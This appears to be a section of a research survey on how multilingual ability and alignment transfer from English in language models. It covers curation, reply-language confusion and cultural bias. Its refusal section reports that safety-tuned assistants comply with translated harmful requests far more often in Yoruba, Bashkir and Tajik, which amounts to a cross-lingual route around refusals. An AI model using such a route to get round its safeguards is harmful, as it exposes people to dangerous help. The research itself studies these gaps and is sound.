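If most multilingual ability comes from the base model, changes to its pretraining data should have large effects in other languages. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes 3-billion-parameter models that the data-curation company DatologyAI trained on equal amounts of English and one other language. Replacing random English web text with text the company had curated improved scores in the other language for 12 of the 13 languages. The average relative improvement was 3.9%, and it rose to 16.9% when the company also curated the text in the other language. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in these results, but they support transfer from English during pretraining and suggest that good text in the language itself matters more.

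Bengali was the only language that did not improve. Its share of the data can't be the reason, because every language made up half of its own mixture. The tokenizer might explain the result by splitting Bengali into more tokens. Bengali documents in the company's source data averaged about 2,500 tokens, while Hindi documents averaged about 1,100. If the documents contained about the same amount of text, a given number of tokens held less than half as much Bengali text as Hindi.

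In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025) also found that data quality matters as well as quantity. They filtered French, German and Chinese data using only good English text as a guide, which improved models trained on each of those languages by 2% to 4%.

*Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) found that translation examples improved translation much more when added during further pretraining than during fine-tuning. We would expect this if fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities the model already has, though the comparison covers only translation.

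### Whether transfer follows the amount of pretraining text

If multilingual gains come from abilities the base model learned in pretraining, tuning should help more in languages that made up a larger share of the pretraining data. A model that has barely learned Icelandic has little ability for tuning to bring out. The relationship should eventually level off or reverse, because a base model that already does well in a language has less room to improve.

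How well a model learns a language, however, probably depends on how much text in that language it is trained on, rather than on the language's share of the data. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 30 languages with varying amounts of English. When the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so that more English meant less text in the other languages, the models' predictions of text in those languages got worse once English exceeded about 40%. When English was added to a fixed 90 billion tokens of the other languages, those predictions hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data.

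The evidence from tuning partly fits the prediction. Llama 2's answers stayed poor in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which were rare in its pretraining data, whatever languages Kew and colleagues added to the tuning data. Training mGPT in English to be less toxic also worked least well in the languages with the least pretraining data. But in the puzzle experiments with reinforcement learning, English training helped Thai and Bengali about as much as German, and slightly more than Chinese, even though Chinese almost certainly had much more pretraining text.

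None of these results isolates the effect of pretraining. Languages with little pretraining text also tend to have different scripts and to be split into more tokens, and either could make transfer harder. The experiments that varied the pretraining mixture used untuned base models, while the tuning experiments mostly started from models whose pretraining was not controlled.

Pretraining also cannot explain why one tuning set helps a language and another harms it. Tülu 2 and Llama 2 Chat, for instance, started from the same base model but moved in opposite directions. Tran and colleagues' experiment shows this even more clearly, because both versions of their training used the same starting model and prompts and differed only in the rule for scoring answers. The win rate in Spanish rose to 18.6% under one rule and fell to 1.5% under the other.

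## Behaviour that English training does not carry into other languages

In many of the experiments so far, English tuning made models better at answering questions and solving puzzles in other languages, but it does not help equally with everything users care about. After English tuning, a model may answer a Korean question in English, comply with a harmful request in Yoruba that it would refuse in English, or judge a Chinese answer by American standards.

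### Replying in the user's language

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues at Cohere (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, tested how often models reply in the wrong language, a problem they call language confusion. It includes replies entirely in the wrong language and replies that switch language for only a line or a word. The team collected 2,600 prompts in 15 languages and ran language identification software on each line of every reply. A reply counted as correct only if all its lines were in the language of the prompt.

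The table compares base models with the assistants that developers made from them, averaged over Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese.

| Model | Correct replies, base model | Correct replies, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

The base version of Llama 2 replied in Korean to every Korean prompt, but the assistant version never did, although it replied to Spanish prompts in Spanish 95.7% of the time. Marchisio and colleagues think the cause is tuning centred on English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same tendency in Llama 3 8B, which often switched language between lines, mostly to English. Meta evidently fixed much of this in its next release, as Llama 3.1 70B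 scored 99.0% over all 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for Llama 3.

The base models' high scores don't make them useful. Command R's base version, for example, often translated a request instead of answering it.

Llama and Command R differ in many ways, so the Cohere team also tuned two versions of the Command R base model, one on English data only and the other on the same kind of English data plus examples in other languages. These examples made up 10% of the second version's fine-tuning set and half of its preference data, and most were machine translations.

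| Version of Command R | Replies with every line in the right language | Share of those without stray words |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| English fine-tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% |
| English fine-tuning and preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Multilingual fine-tuning and preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| Base model with five examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 100.0% |

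English tuning made the model worse at replying in the user's language, but adding a small share of translated text made it better at this than it was before tuning. Stray words were harder to fix, and preference tuning made them more common in both versions.

English fine-tuning taught the model to follow explicit instructions about which language to reply in. On 4,500 English prompts that asked for a reply in another language, the base model succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% after English fine-tuning and 78.2% after multilingual fine-tuning. So the model can learn from English to obey "Reply in French", but not to answer a French question in French without being told to.

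Some of the confusion arises because a model usually draws each token at random from the more probable ones, so it can pick an English word when no Chinese word is clearly the best choice. In 15 Chinese replies from Command R, Marchisio and colleagues found nine places where the model switched to English. Its probabilities were much more evenly spread there than elsewhere, with an average entropy of 1.23 compared with 0.36. The share of replies without stray words rose from 86.5% with sampling at full randomness to 97.2% when the model always chose the most probable token.

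Tran and colleagues built a remedy into preference tuning. Their Llama 3 model initially replied in the right language to only 75.8% of Spanish, Russian, German and French requests. After two rounds of training with their first rule, which used only the middle-layer similarity to English answers, $r$, the rate was 0.6%. Their second rule adds the language check, which compares an answer's final-layer state, $y_L$, with the average state of text in the target language, $c_{\mathrm{target}}$, and in English, $c_{\mathrm{en}}$:

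$$\phi = \cos(y_L, c_{\mathrm{target}}) - \cos(y_L, c_{\mathrm{en}})$$

The adjusted score is

$$r' = \sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\phi - r)\big)\, r$$

Suppose a German answer and an English one both have a similarity of 0.8, but $\phi$ is 0.4 for the German answer and −0.4 for the English one. Their adjusted scores are 0.36 and 0.28, so DPO favours the German answer. With this rule, the share of replies in the right language rose to 88.6%.

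A developer could easily miss that the first rule failed. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 10, the model's score in Russian rose from 6.01 to 7.78 after two rounds, while the share of its replies written in Russian fell from 57% to 14%.

### Why a few examples can fix the reply language

English examples can't tell a model which language to use for a Korean question. They fit two rules equally well: reply in the language of the request ($A$), or always reply in English ($B$). If a learner weighed these rules by how well they predict the answers $y_i$ to the requests $x_i$, its odds after seeing the data $D$ would be

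$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Each English example multiplies the odds by 1, so the odds stay the same however many there are. A single Korean question with a Korean answer shifts the odds heavily toward the first rule, because that answer is almost impossible under the second.

Tuning does not follow this formula exactly. English examples pushed Command R towards English, presumably because making English words more probable everywhere is an easy way to fit them. But the formula helps explain why five examples in the prompt were enough. Marchisio and colleagues translated five English questions and answers into languages other than that of the request they were testing. For a Korean request, the examples could therefore teach the base model the rule but not any Korean.

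There is no similar shortcut for quality, because whether a Korean answer is good depends on its facts, phrasing and politeness, and a model can learn little about any of these from one example. Tran and colleagues' results also suggest that reply language and quality are largely separate. Their second rule raised the average win rate in the four languages other than English from 11.0% to 17.5%. If replies in the wrong language never win, the improvement in reply language alone would account for only about 1.9 of those 6.4 points, and the rest must come from better answers.

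### Refusing harmful requests

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested three small open assistants on 572 harmful requests, which they translated from English into 13 other languages. They translated the replies back into English, and a classifier judged whether the model had complied. The table shows the compliance rates in eight of the languages.

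| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 2.4% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Refusal carried over from English almost completely to Spanish and German, but mostly failed in Yoruba. The amount of text in a language can't be the only reason, because all three models complied more often in Japanese and Korean than in Thai, which has less text.

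Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 14B and added three languages. The model complied with 4.9% of the requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. If a model misunderstands a request and writes something useless, the classifier may count the reply as compliance because the model did not refuse. The requests were also machine-translated, and Ivanova checked the new translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which helps least with Bashkir.

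To look for a cause, Wang and colleagues took the difference between a model's average internal state for harmful requests and its average state for harmless ones in each language. Earlier work on English had linked the direction of this difference to refusal. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, so the models seem to use much the same internal signal for refusal in German as in English.

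A shared signal can still be too weak in some languages to cause a refusal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request's state lies beyond some threshold along this direction. If harmful English requests average two standard deviations past the threshold, the model refuses about 98% of them. If harmful Yoruba requests average half a standard deviation short of it, the model refuses only about 31%.

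Wang and colleagues give this kind of explanation. They found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in other languages than in English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is near 1 for two cleanly separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. The model complied far more often in Yoruba than in German despite its higher score in Yoruba, so this score doesn't explain the differences between languages well. Ivanova's scores fit better, at 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir.

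Ivanova also found that only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one in the layer that both studies focus on. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, although similar signals appeared in other layers. The claim of a universal direction therefore seems to hold mainly for languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably.

Refusal may transfer less well than Li and colleagues' toxicity training because a model must understand a request before it can refuse it, whereas the toxicity training only had to suppress something in the model's own output. More English refusal examples would not help much if the model can't recognise that a Tajik request is harmful. However, both studies used finished assistants and did not control which languages their developers had used in safety training, so they do not directly test English-only training.

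### Preferences that suit another culture

Ryan and colleagues found that alignment also changes whose opinions a model expresses. They used 245 survey questions on topics such as politics and religion, which representative samples of people in seven countries had answered. If $P$ is the share of probability a model gives to each answer and $Q_c$ is the share of people in country $c$ who chose it, the model's agreement with that country is

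$$A_c = 1 - \mathrm{JSD}(P, Q_c)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that do not overlap. Small differences in JSD can reflect large disagreements. On a yes-or-no question, a model that splits its answers 70 to 30 still has 97% agreement (1 − JSD) with a country whose answers split evenly.

The table shows the model's agreement with the United States minus its agreement with another country, in percentage points.

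| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other assistants moved in the same direction. Every base model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans, and every assistant agreed more with Americans. The difference between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly.

This is a reason to be careful about calling transfer a benefit. An English preference can carry over perfectly and still be wrong for the user. American raters, for instance, might prefer advice to open a present at once and thank the giver, while in China it is often more polite to open it later. A simple way to describe this is to divide the score of an English reward model into two parts:

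$$r_{\mathrm{en}}(x,y) = q(x,y) + c_{\mathrm{en}}(x,y)$$

Here $q$ stands for qualities that people value everywhere, such as a correct and clear answer, and $c_{\mathrm{en}}$ for preferences particular to the raters' culture. Chinese users would want $q + c_{\mathrm{zh}}$ instead. Both scores rank a pair of answers the same way when one is much clearer than the other, but if the answers are equally clear and differ only in their advice about presents, the English score may rank the wrong one higher. Training with the English score can therefore raise a model's average score in Chinese while making its answers about social customs worse.

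Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference tuning has little influence on topics missing from its prompts. They used Starling's reward model to score different countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched how favourably American adults rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the assistant trained with this reward model hardly picked up its ranking and stayed close to its base model.

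In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) tested whether preferences from native speakers work better than translated ones. They collected 3,490 questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most about the speakers' own cultures, including social norms, everyday customs and proverbs. Native speakers rated answers from nine language models on a scale of 1 to 10. The team then trained four smaller assistants with DPO on the best and worst answers to each question, and compared them with versions trained on translated UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4o scored the assistants' answers to 150 separate questions per culture, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

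| Model | Arabic, before | Arabic, translated pairs | Arabic, native pairs | Chinese, before | Chinese, translated pairs | Chinese, native pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.33 | 5.77 | 5.85 | 6.49 | 6.38 | 6.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.62 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.29 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.30 | 3.88 | 3.87 | 3.78 | 4.16 | 4.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.11 | 2.22 | 2.39 | 3.53 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

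Native preference pairs gave the best result in seven of the eight comparisons. Averaged over the four models, translated pairs produced about three quarters of the native pairs' gain in Arabic but only about a sixth in Chinese. The native Arabic set produced its larger gain with only about a third as many examples as the translated set.

The native pairs are about culture and the UltraFeedback pairs cover all topics, so the comparison changes the subject of the pairs as well as their source. HelpSteer3, another dataset in the study, helps separate the two effects because it contains human preferences on general topics that were not translated from English. Training on its 1,100 Chinese pairs lowered the average score from 5.27 to 5.03. Native preferences alone therefore did not help with questions about Chinese culture, and the subject of the pairs probably mattered more. A developer who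 wants a model to give good advice about Chinese customs apparently needs preference pairs on that subject.

### Less-resourced languages

A language can have many speakers but little text for training. According to Ivanova, Yoruba has 47 million native speakers and Polish has 40 million, but Polish scores 4 and Yoruba 2 on a common 0-to-5 scale of resources for language technology.

We would expect preferences learned from English to help less in such languages, because the reward model has to read the answers. Suppose it picks the better of two answers with probability $p$ and makes its mistakes at random. Its wrong choices cancel out some of the right ones, which leaves a share of

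$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

of the signal that a perfect judge would give. For the English-trained Llama reward model in Hong and colleagues' study, this share would be 59% in Spanish, 40% in Chinese and only about 9% on Chinese chat questions. All four languages they translated into have plenty of text, and a model that reads Yoruba poorly could easily do worse.

The evidence from training is mixed. Reinforcement learning on English puzzles helped less in Telugu and Swahili than training in those languages did, but it still produced large gains in both. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning helps models that start strong and does little for weak ones. Mistral fits this pattern, but Llama 3.1 started with the second-lowest score in all three languages and gained more than any other model in each, including 1.1 points in Chinese. A low starting score may rule out a gain only when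 the model lacks the necessary knowledge altogether.

Alignment can also widen gaps between varieties of English. In Ryan and colleagues' secret-word test, Mistral's base model scored around 8% on American, Nigerian and Indian speakers' conversations alike. Supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat raised its accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

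For a language that a model knows poorly, more text in that language may help much more than better preference data. In Guo and colleagues' Japanese tests, preference tuning on their native data raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 2.63 to 3.11. A version that other developers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions scored 5.69 before preference tuning and 6.01 after it. Even before preference tuning, that version came close to Llama 3.3 70B, which is almost nine times its size and scored 5.82.
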